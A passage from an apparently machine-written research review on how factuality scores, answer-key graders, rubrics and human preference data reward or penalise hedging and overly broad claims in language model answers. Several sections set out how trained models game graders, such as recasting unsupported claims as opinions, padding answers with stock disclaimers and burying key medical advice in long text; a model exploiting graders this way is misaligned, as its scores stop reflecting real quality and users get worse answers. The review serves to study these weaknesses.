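Fact checkers may leave out broad or vague sentences for other reasons. Metropolitansky and Larson's extractor, Claimify, discards a whole sentence if any part of it is ambiguous and the context does not settle the meaning. Abu Ahmad and colleagues argue that overclaiming usually makes a claim not worth checking. If they are right, a checker will leave out many of the claims most likely to be too broad, but they did not measure how often this happens.

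People also disagree about what is checkable. In Metropolitansky and Larson's study, three annotators, including one of the two authors, marked whether each sentence contained a factual claim. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored only 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round.

### Raising the score without adding information

Imagine that an answer about a drug trial contains five claims:

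| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The trial included 100 patients | Supported |
| Eighty of the patients benefited | Supported |
| The trial lasted 12 weeks | Supported |
| The drug works in children | Unsupported |
| The benefit lasts for years | Unsupported |

The precision is 3/5, or 60%. If the writer changes the last two sentences to "I believe the drug will work in children" and "My guess is that the benefit will last for years", an extractor that skips opinions and predictions will return only the three supported claims. The precision then rises to 3/3, or 100%, although the reader has learned nothing more about the drug.

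The new version tells the reader that the writer is unsure, which may be an honest improvement. But the score would be the same if the writer had deleted both sentences, and it doesn't depend on whether the guesses are reasonable.

F1@K reduces the gain but does not remove it. If K is 5, recall is 3/5 both before and after the change, and the overall score rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The writer could then reach 1.00 by adding two safe claims, such as "some patients benefited" and "the patients received the drug". This example follows from the formulas and the published instructions, and it does not show how often trained models exploit the weakness.

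A separate certainty score, such as the one Abu Ahmad and colleagues use, could reveal the change in wording. But they average their score over a whole paragraph, so it cannot show whether the hedges apply to the unsupported claims or the well-supported ones.

### Why a supported claim can still be too broad

VeriScore's rules do allow for exceptions, since a single contradicting source makes a claim unsupported, but such sources seldom turn up. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results. They found support for 55% of the claims and insufficient evidence for 40%, and marked only 2.8% as contradicted and 2.2% as having evidence on both sides. One possible reason is that VeriScore uses the claim itself as the search query, which may favour pages that repeat it.

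A better search would not always help. Suppose ten trials found that a drug prevents falls in people over 65, and nobody has tested it in younger people. All ten trials appear to support "the drug prevents falls", and none contradicts it. A yes-or-no verdict records that the sources agree with the claim, but not that the claim also covers people they didn't study.

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger found signs of this problem when they compared TriQua with a checker that judges each claim as a whole. TriQua splits a claim into a core statement and its qualifiers, such as a time or a place, and checks each part. They examined 50 claims that TriQua had rejected but that both the whole-claim checker and the dataset's labels counted as supported. In 23 cases, the claim was faulty, for example because it overclaimed or had the wrong scope. In another 20, TriQua was too strict or made a mistake. The sample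 contained only disagreements, so it doesn't show how common such errors are, but it suggests that closer checking finds more faulty claims but also raises more false alarms.

TriQua also gives partial credit. It counts the core statement and each qualifier as one unit apiece, and the score is the share of units that are supported. "The drug prevented falls in people over 65 during a 12-week trial" could earn three units, while "the drug prevents falls" could earn only one. Stating limits can therefore raise the overall score of a longer answer that contains some errors, because it adds supported units. But TriQua checks only the qualifiers that are present, so it doesn't penalize leaving out a necessary one.

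### ConflictScore

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose a way to count disagreement between sources. Their method splits an answer into claims, then labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. It produces two scores, and lower is better for both:

CS-C = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents / all claims

CS-R = average over all claims of: contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents)

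In the main ConflictScore example, someone asks the AI search engine Perplexity whether we should all get vaccinated, and it answers that vaccination is strongly recommended for everyone. Two of the four documents it retrieved support this claim, and two contradict it because they describe exceptions such as severe allergies. The claim's ratio is therefore 0.5. An answer that mentions the exceptions has a ratio of 0, because ConflictScore counts partial support and all four documents support at least part of that answer.

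The difference from FActScore is clearest in a longer example with six claims. Each claim has at least one supporting document, so FActScore would give the answer a perfect 1.0, according to Liu, Halfaker and colleagues. But four also have contradicting documents, which gives a CS-C of 0.67 and a CS-R of 0.38.

With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the labeller, the method found 90% of the conflicts in their benchmark of 2,293 cases and reported a false conflict in only 2% of the other cases. However, more than half of the cases come from datasets whose creators planted false information, such as the wrong founding date for a university. These contradictions are probably easier to detect than an exception to a general claim.

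The researchers then asked three models to write reports on 100 topics from sources that disagreed. On average, just over half of the claims in each report had conflicting evidence. Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge disagreement lowered CS-C by only 0.01 to 0.02. More detailed instructions, which included naming the source of each finding, raised CS-C from 0.54 to 0.56 for one model, Qwen3-32B.

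Liu, Halfaker and colleagues suspect that splitting the reports into claims is partly responsible. A balanced sentence such as "one study found a benefit, but another found none" can become two claims, each contradicted by the other study. A report that presents both sides may then score as badly as one that ignores the disagreement. They acknowledge that the score for a statement with exceptions may also depend on whether the extractor keeps it whole.

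The conflicts it finds can still be useful feedback. After receiving them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reconsidered its answers to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, and its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. It reached 86.8% when the prompt only encouraged it to consider the evidence. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose less with the feedback, from 84.2% to 85.2%. Because the models chose between fixed answers, the experiment did not test whether they could limit a claim's scope.

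ConflictScore also treats all sources alike, so one unreliable website can make a sound claim look disputed. It can detect an overgeneralisation only if a document contradicts the claim. "The drug prevents falls" would get a perfect score of 0 when checked against the ten trials of older people, whereas SmoothScore's judge could mark it down because the judge's instructions cover scope directly.

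## Answer keys and rubrics

A claim checker has to find its own evidence. When a question has one short answer, researchers can write it down in advance, and the grader only has to compare a response with this key. When a question has no single right answer, they can write a rubric. People write the rules in both cases, so we can read them to work out which wordings score well.

### How answer keys treat a hedge

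*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A language model compares each response with the answer key and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grading prompt includes worked examples, most of them about the names of Barack Obama's children. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions and revised the prompt. The table shows the marks each prompt prescribes when the key is "Malia and Sasha".

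| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Malia and Sasha, "but I'm not sure" | Correct | Correct |
| The child may be called James, but please check | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "I don't know" | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| Three possible pairs of names, one of them right | Incorrect | Not attempted |
| "Malia" | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia, but "I'm not sure about the other one" | Not attempted | Not attempted |

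A hedged answer gets full credit if it is right and is marked wrong if it isn't. The two prompts differ only on the response with three pairs. Under the revised prompt, when a response mentions several candidates, the grader marks the one it eventually commits to. If it never commits to one, it counts as not attempted. Haas and colleagues made the change after running the old grader ten times on each response and reading the responses whose marks varied most. Hedges and soft refusals were among the patterns the old grader marked inconsistently.

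Some hedges do keep a faulty answer from being marked incorrect. "Malia" alone is incorrect, but "Malia" with an admission of doubt about the second name counts as not attempted. Likewise, if the key is 120,000, "100k" is incorrect under both prompts, but "around 100k" is not attempted because the approximate figure neither confirms nor contradicts the key. "More than 50k" also counts as not attempted, although it is true.

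Later graders vary in how much they specify:

- Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, include an example in which the response disclaims knowledge of who proposed a thought experiment, then suggests two philosophers, one of whom is right. The correct mark is "not attempted". Their prompt has no example of a hedge on a single right answer.
- *Cortex* (2026) uses a much shorter prompt with no examples. The paper describes the "not attempted" mark as covering uncertainty as well as refusals, so a grader could plausibly put "I'm not sure, but Rome" there.
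- *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) adds a fourth mark, "unknown", for cases in which the grader can't tell whether the response matches the key.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* also reports a "hedging rate", and *SimpleQA Verified* has a similar column. Both figures are the share of questions marked as not attempted. They include refusals and exclude correct answers that were hedged, so they don't measure how often a model hedges.

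A grader may also not follow its written rules. Wei and colleagues informally read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the marks, but in the EMBER tests described earlier, judges rejected many correct answers because of an added hedge.

Answer keys provide little evidence about scope, because SimpleQA's question writers had to settle the scope of each answer in the question itself. The prompt's rule for numbers suggests how such a grader would treat quantifiers. If the key were "80 of the 100 patients", "all patients" would contradict it and count as incorrect. "Most patients" means more than 50 of the 100, so it resembles "more than 50k" and would be a non-attempt, as would "some patients". Nobody appears to have tested this inference. If it is right, the grader would reward neither overgeneralising nor saying too little, but it would give "most" no more credit than "some".

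### When guessing beats "I don't know"

Suppose a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. If a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*. "I don't know" scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves more generally that, whatever a model believes about which answers are right, abstaining is never its best response to a grader that gives only 1 or 0 and scores abstentions 0.

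Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined work this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates quality from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing invented facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues also argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that testing for accuracy alone rewards unwarranted guessing.

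The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, *t*, and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*, so a model should answer only if its confidence exceeds the threshold. The table shows the expected score of an answer at four levels of confidence. "I don't know" always scores 0.

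| Threshold | Penalty for an error | 30% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.80 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.00 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3.

Wei and colleagues had already suggested subtracting points for errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds that the question should state the threshold. Otherwise, a cautious model and a bold one may both be behaving sensibly, and their ranking depends on an undisclosed penalty.

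Applying the penalty to results from *SimpleQA Verified* shows how much it matters. We calculated the last two columns, in points per 100 questions, from the published figures. All three models date from 2025.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | +11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | −19.7 | −138.7 |
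| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | +2.9 | −29.7 |

GPT-4.1 is twice as accurate as Claude Opus 4, but it falls behind when wrong answers carry a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 3, Claude Opus 4 also overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro, though a model that refused every question would beat all three. The models might have answered differently if the researchers had told them about a penalty.

AA-Omniscience uses a penalty of 1 for wrong answers. Its instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not the size of the penalty. Only three of the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have placed fourth. They acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest that a future version could halve the penalty.

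SimpleQA's main measure is a compromise. It is an F-score, which combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of attempted questions that it gets right. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect answers and *n* non-attempts,

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues show that a model can always raise its expected F-score by answering when it is more than 50% sure. The formula implies an even lower threshold, because one more answer helps whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the model's current F-score. The F-score therefore discourages wild guesses but still rewards some answers that are probably wrong. GPT-4.1, for example, had an F-score of 39.9%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 20% chance of being right.

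### What a hedge is worth

These calculations compare answering with abstaining. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but Rome" expresses doubt but still gives an answer, so its score depends on how the grader classifies it. Under SimpleQA's prompt, a hedged right answer gets the full point. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit to answers that express uncertainty, which is true of "I don't know" but not of every hedged answer.

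The table compares three possible rules when an error costs one point.

| How the grader treats a hedged answer | Plain, 60% sure | Hedged, 60% sure | Plain, 30% sure | Hedged, 30% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the hedge | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Marks it as not attempted | 0.20 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Marks it as correct if right and not attempted if wrong | 0.20 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.30 |

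If the grader ignores hedges, a model gets the same score whether it hedges its doubtful answers, all its answers or none. Any other grader used in training could then determine whether the model hedges. For example, the OpenAssistant reward model scored hedged phrases far below plain ones, so training a policy against both graders would discourage hedging.

If a hedged answer gets no points, hedging scores the same as abstaining. When wrong answers lose a point, a model that is 60% sure gives up an expected 0.20 points by hedging, or 0.60 if errors carry no penalty. A model that is 30% sure gains by hedging when errors lose a point. But "I'm not sure, but Rome" still scores no more than "I don't know", even though it gives a reader who can look up Rome a useful lead.

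Under the third rule, a hedge protects the score if the answer is wrong and doesn't lower it if the answer is right, so the best strategy is to hedge every answer unless something else penalises excessive hedging. SimpleQA's treatment of "around" comes close to this rule for numbers, if the grader accepts "around 120k" as matching the key.

None of the three rules rewards a model for answering every question while hedging only its low-confidence answers. To reward that, the score would have to depend on how well the model's stated confidence matches its chance of being right.

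### What rubrics reward

Rubrics can cover much longer answers, and their criteria can mention scope and certainty directly. In practice, most criteria reward a response for including something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the rubrics for 500 prompts. They also compared a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training on medical rubrics. The last two columns show the share of each type of criterion that the model's responses met, weighted by points.

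| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists particular items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All criteria that reward including something** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
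| Avoids forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| **All criteria that penalise errors or forbidden content** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% of the weight fits neither group. Mahmoud and colleagues think the imbalance arises because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain, but not all the ways it could be misleading or overconfident.

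As the model met more criteria, its responses grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Three strong judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without a rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's response on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The study doesn't prove that the balance of criteria caused the decline, because the researchers did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

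### Why a caveat can earn more than an accurate scope

Mahmoud and colleagues did not measure scope, but their figures on the types of criteria suggest how rubrics treat it.

Almost half of the weight is for stating specific facts, which rubric writers often express as generics. One criterion requires stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A response that made this claim about "all pregnancies" or "most pregnancies" would probably meet it. The unwarranted "all" would lose points only if another criterion forbade it or required the whole response to be accurate, and such criteria carry little weight.

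A stock caveat can earn points directly. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, showed the largest gain of any category in training, from 25.6% to 60.4%. But "all patients benefit, but consult your doctor first" is as broad and as certain as "all patients benefit", so a policy could learn to sound careful without hedging or narrowing its claims.

Adding a criterion for scope would help only if the judge enforced it. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit but all three stronger judges did not. In 16.6% of them, the response made the main claim but left out a reason, contrast or qualifier that the criterion required. The paper gives no separate figure for qualifiers. A stronger training judge made about one-seventh as many errors, but the mix of error types was similar.

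Stock wording is also easy to learn when many rubrics reward it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, note that training sets repeat criteria such as "well-organized" across many prompts, so a shortcut that satisfies one of these criteria raises scores on many prompts. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and had two judges grade its answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score from the judge used in training rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. A difference in strictness could explain a constant gap between the scores, but not why they moved in opposite directions. A disclaimer that fits any medical question is probably another such shortcut, although the study did not examine disclaimers separately.

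### HealthBench and uncertainty

HealthBench, a test built from 5,000 medical conversations, is more balanced. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and some criteria carry negative points. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 76.1% of the weight goes to criteria that reward including something and 22.5% to criteria that penalise errors or undesirable content. Safety disclaimers make up 18.6%, more than twice their share in the training rubrics.

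The score for a response is

score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

Separate rubrics make it possible to reward a hedge in one conversation and penalise it in another. Suppose two rubrics each offer ten positive points. In the first conversation the evidence is uncertain, and five of the points are for saying so. In the second the answer is well established, and a criterion worth −5 applies to any response that casts doubt on it. A policy that hedges in both conversations gains 50 percentage points in the first and loses 50 in the second, so it can do better overall only by hedging when the evidence is uncertain and not when the answer is well established.

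This works only if rubric writers include criteria that reward necessary hedges and criteria that penalise needless ones. If the first kind is more common, a policy gains on average by always hedging. The overall balance of HealthBench's weights makes that a reasonable concern, but those weights cover all kinds of content, so they cannot be used to tell how its hedging criteria are split between the two kinds.

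### How extra content offsets a serious fault

Even when a rubric penalises an overgeneralisation, a response can earn the points back elsewhere. Consider an invented rubric for the trial in which 80 of 100 patients benefited:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States that the drug benefited patients | 5 |
| Advises the reader to consult a doctor | 3 |
| Mentions possible side effects | 2 |
| Claims that the drug benefits all patients | −5 |

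"Eighty of the 100 patients benefited" earns 5 of the 10 positive points, or 50%. "The drug benefits all patients, but it may have side effects, so consult your doctor" earns 10 points and loses 5, also 50%. Without the last criterion, the second answer would have scored 100%. The points for its two caveats offset the penalty for the false "all", although neither caveat corrects it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in medical training. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics whose points a judge added up, then tested it on HealthBench. Its score on the criteria written for individual conversations rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which the researchers kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria cover whether a response makes the right decision for the user, such as stating clearly that someone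 needs emergency care. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria for that case, one of which was that the response should not bury the referral in unnecessary text.

The researchers also measured the incentive before any training. They edited the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward:

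| Edit | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Remove the most important advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing alone changed an answer's reward by about one point, so the last three changes are too small to distinguish from noise. If the effects are additive, a policy that removed the key advice and named one more item would gain more than six points.

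Cutting the trained model's answers by 42% left its score on the physicians' agreed criteria about the same, so length was not the main cause of the decline. But when the researchers kept the wording of the training criteria and gave credit only if every criterion in a group was met, training recovered about a third of the loss. This is good evidence that adding up points causes part of the decline. The paper makes the stronger claim that the medical criteria are not a cause, but two-thirds of the loss remained, and missing criteria could explain some of it, as Mahmoud and colleagues suggest.

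A language model, not a clinician, applied the physicians' criteria. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the original model's medical answers, one in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. But in creative and other writing tasks, both judges preferred the trained model almost every time, perhaps because few of those tasks depend on a single decision that extra content can hide.

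## How preference data and rater instructions shape the scores

The author of a rubric decides how many points a caveat is worth, but a reward model learns how to treat "might" and "I'm certain" from thousands of choices that raters make between responses. Those choices depend on what the raters can check and what the developer asked them to look for.

### From a ranking to a policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking gave six to 36 preference pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these pairs, then used it to train a policy, penalizing the policy for drifting too far from its starting model.

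Contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and most comparisons had only one rater. But reward models trained on some contractors' choices learned more than individual quirks, since their accuracy fell only from 72.4% to 69.6% when they were tested on other contractors' choices. If raters share a dislike of hedges, a reward model will probably learn that too, and hiring more raters of the same kind won't remove it.

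Some of the raters' choices may not reflect real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot when they have no settled opinion. In two preference datasets, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. That result concerns harm rather than hedging, but it suggests that labels can depend heavily on which raters a developer keeps.

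### Hedges and strengtheners in preference data

Zhou and colleagues searched for hedges and strengtheners in four public datasets used to train the OpenAssistant reward model, which scored hedged phrases far below plain ones. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows how often a text with such wording was rejected.

| Wording | In chosen texts | In rejected texts | Share rejected |
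|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 52.9% |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52.0% |

Strengtheners and hedges were both slightly more common in rejected texts, so the raters did not favour strengtheners. In direct comparisons, they chose plain texts 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty, not in favour of certainty. The comparison between hedged and strengthened texts is the best evidence for this, because both did about equally badly against plain texts.

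The counts do not show that the hedges caused the rejections. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine chatbots on multiple-choice questions, hedged answers were right 32% of the time and answers with a strengthener 53%. If the texts in the preference data follow the same pattern, raters who chose the better answer regardless of hedging would still have rejected hedged texts more often.

Length is a less likely explanation. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examined one of the four datasets, Anthropic's collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Longer responses have more room for hedges, so length alone should make hedges a little more common in the chosen responses.

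The counts also have two weaknesses. One of the datasets has "Synthetic" in its name, so some of its labels may not come from people. The search also used lists of 105 hedges and 76 strengtheners drawn from chatbots' answers to exam questions, and these lists may work less well on other kinds of text. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) criticises such lists for missing context. For example, "I'm sure you'll enjoy the party" contains a strengthener but doesn't indicate how certain a factual claim is.

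### Models before and after human feedback

If raters' choices discourage hedging, models should hedge less after training on those choices. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the original model, one further trained on example answers, and one also trained with human feedback. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, and the third did the reverse. The LLaMA-2 models showed a similar reversal between the original and chat versions, but the chat versions had received both kinds of training, so that comparison can't separate their effects.

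Raters preferred plain text to both hedges and strengtheners, but strengtheners still came out ahead, probably because of the prompts. Of the 49 prompts, 40 asked for some expression of certainty or doubt, so a plain answer followed the instruction poorly. A model limited to hedges and strengtheners would do better with a strengthener, which the OpenAssistant reward model also scored higher.

Six of the nine chatbots in the larger test used significantly more strengtheners than hedges, but two of the smaller ones, LLaMA-2 7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges. Developers also change other things between versions of a model, so the GPT-3 comparison is only suggestive.

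### What a hedge is worth to a reader

A rater might mark down a hedged answer because it is less useful. Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to hedges in a game about the capitals of little-known countries. An AI assistant suggested an answer, and the player either relied on it or looked the answer up. Players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up.

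In the first version, players saw only Marvin's opening words and relied on plain statements almost as often as on strengtheners (nearly 90% of the time). Readers therefore seem to take an unhedged statement as a confident one. A chatbot that answers every question with a plain statement will sound sure of every answer, even if it never writes "I'm certain".

The other three versions each had 25 new players and lasted 50 rounds, with feedback after every decision. In one, Marvin always used strengtheners for right answers and hedges for wrong ones. In the remaining two, it made five mistakes of one kind during the first 20 rounds.

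| Marvin's behaviour | Players' accuracy in miscalibrated rounds | Players' accuracy in calibrated rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Always calibrated | – | 97% |
| Sometimes sure of wrong answers | 76% | 86% |
| Sometimes unsure of right answers | 66% | 98% |

Players recovered fully after Marvin hedged needlessly, but not after it was confidently wrong. After the false confidence, they also relied on more of its hedged answers (9%, compared with 3% in the control setting), although every hedged answer was wrong. The researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to filter out people who were not trying, so less attentive users might do worse.

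In this game, half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so a player who always relied on it would expect to score zero. A player who relied only on the unhedged answers could score 25 when the hedges were accurate. But raters comparing two responses lose nothing by choosing a confident answer that turns out to be wrong, and they don't see whether a model's hedges are reliable over many questions.

### Assertive wording and unnoticed errors

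Raters may also choose confident answers because they don't notice the mistakes in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* with 1,500 responses from five language models. The models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions.

The researchers used hidden instructions to vary the model's tone. In one they asked it to respond "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and in another to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, a second looked for errors and was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and a third rated how assertive and complex each response was. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

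The table shows the share of responses in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. The same was true when counting only misrepresentations of information from the prompt, which the researchers found in 19.3% of assertive responses and the crowdworkers in 2.6%.

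The gap is large, but the researchers' error rates are imprecise. Their percentages fit about 6 errors in 48 cautious responses, 12 in 59 normal ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones, so the differences between tones could easily be due to chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the crowdworkers' error rates come from many more responses, and a real increase in accuracy seems unlikely to explain why those rates fell as the tone became more assertive.

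The instructions changed the content of the responses as well as the wording. Cautious responses were often shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model answered that it didn't know much about the subject and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% with the cautious instruction. We therefore can't tell how much of the effect would remain if the only difference were an added "I think".

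Assertiveness ratings also correlated with ratings of overall quality, at 0.68. This figure probably exaggerates the effect of assertive wording, because the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is usually more persuasive than a bad one, whatever its tone. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether assertiveness raises quality ratings or higher quality makes responses seem more assertive.

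Other results suggest that raters' general impression of a response affects their specific judgements. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues included responses that were written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers correctly marked them as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, although their instructions said to judge facts regardless of the prompt. When the researchers modelled the overall quality scores, refusals lowered them most, while factual errors had a much smaller effect.

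### Marking correctness and stating a preference

The EMBER benchmark seems to contradict these findings, because its human judges were almost equally accurate whether or not the answers contained hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* concludes that people judge the content of an answer and ignore the hedges.

The tasks differed, however. EMBER's judges had a reference answer, so they could compare "I'm not sure, but Rome" with "Rome" without considering how confident the speaker was. Hosking's crowdworkers had to look up the facts themselves. Raters who state a preference may not check the facts at all, and some have very little guidance. Hosking and colleagues told raters of overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important and to imagine how happy they would be with the response.

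A hedge should not affect a judgement about whether "Rome" matches the reference answer, but it can reasonably affect whether someone relies on the answer or prefers it to another. A person could therefore mark a hedged answer as correct and still choose the plain version. Tone probably matters more when facts are hard to check, because confidence is then one of the few clues. These differences would reconcile the results, but none of these studies gave the same people the same answers under all three conditions.

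EMBER's human study used 100 questions and nine judges, with a different group of three judging each version of the answers. Because no one saw more than one version, the results can't show how often a hedge would have changed one person's verdict. The results make it unlikely that people penalize hedges as heavily as some LLM judges do, but the study was too small to rule out a slight bias, such as the differences of a few percentage points found in the preference data.

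### Instructions that reward hedging

A developer's instructions can push raters towards hedges. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a simple question had a fairly clear answer. They thought a pumpkin would probably explode if you fired a cannonball straight at it at high speed. When asked what would happen, InstructGPT wrote that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, then listed factors such as the cannonball's density and several possible outcomes.

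They suspected that their own instructions were partly responsible. They had told contractors to reward "epistemic humility", meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's knowledge. The contractors may have rewarded hedges in general, and the reward model may have learned to do the same. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They also chose the example to illustrate the problem and did not measure how often the problem occurred.

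The instructions printed in the paper are for its final evaluations and don't mention humility. They even discourage hedging when a question has a false premise. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response should correct the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear". These instructions also put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness for most tasks, whereas the contractors who labelled the training data had to put helpfulness first. A contractor following the training priorities might prefer a direct but doubtful answer that a contractor following the evaluation priorities would reject.

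The order of the questions can affect ratings. Hosking and colleagues collected overall ratings from people who had first checked for errors and from people who had not. In almost every case, the ratings of those who had checked were more closely related to the errors. Asking raters to look for overgeneralisation before they choose a response might therefore make the choice depend more on scope, but the study's error types did not include scope in this sense.

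### How a slight preference can grow

The differences that Zhou and colleagues found in the preference data are small, while the OpenAssistant reward model's penalty for hedges was large. We can use the Bradley–Terry formula to compare them. Suppose the 9% gap means that raters choose the plain text in 54.5% of pairs and the hedged text in 45.5%. A reward model that matched this exactly would give the plain text a lead of

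ln(0.545 / 0.455) ≈ 0.18 points

The OpenAssistant model scored plain phrases an average of 5.9 points higher than hedged ones, a gap more than 30 times as large. The comparison is rough because the model scored short phrases rather than full responses, but it suggests that the model learned a much stronger penalty for hedging than the raters' choices justified.

Even a lead of 0.18 could have a large effect on the policy. InstructGPT's training in its basic form maximises

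reward − β × ln(policy's probability of the response / starting model's probability)

where β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose two versions of an answer differ only in a hedge. If training reached the best possible policy under this formula, the odds of writing the plain version would be

new odds = starting odds × e^(lead / β)

OpenAI set β to 0.02. With a lead of 0.18, the exponent is 9 and the odds of an unhedged answer rise by a factor of about 8,000. A model that initially hedged half of such answers would almost stop hedging. If β were 1, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.2, and the policy would hedge about as often as raters preferred it to. Real training usually stops well short of the best possible policy, so actual changes should be smaller. If instructions made raters slightly prefer the hedged version, a policy could learn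 to hedge almost every time by the same formula.

To look for this kind of growth, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 preference pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four of their reward models had been trained. Raters chose the response structured as a list 65.5% of the time when the other was not, and the response containing jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The reward models chose the more structured response in 89.5% of test pairs. Part of that increase can be explained without any error in the model, because a reward model always picks the response with the higher score. If two responses differed only in structure, even a slightly higher score for lists would make it choose the list every time.

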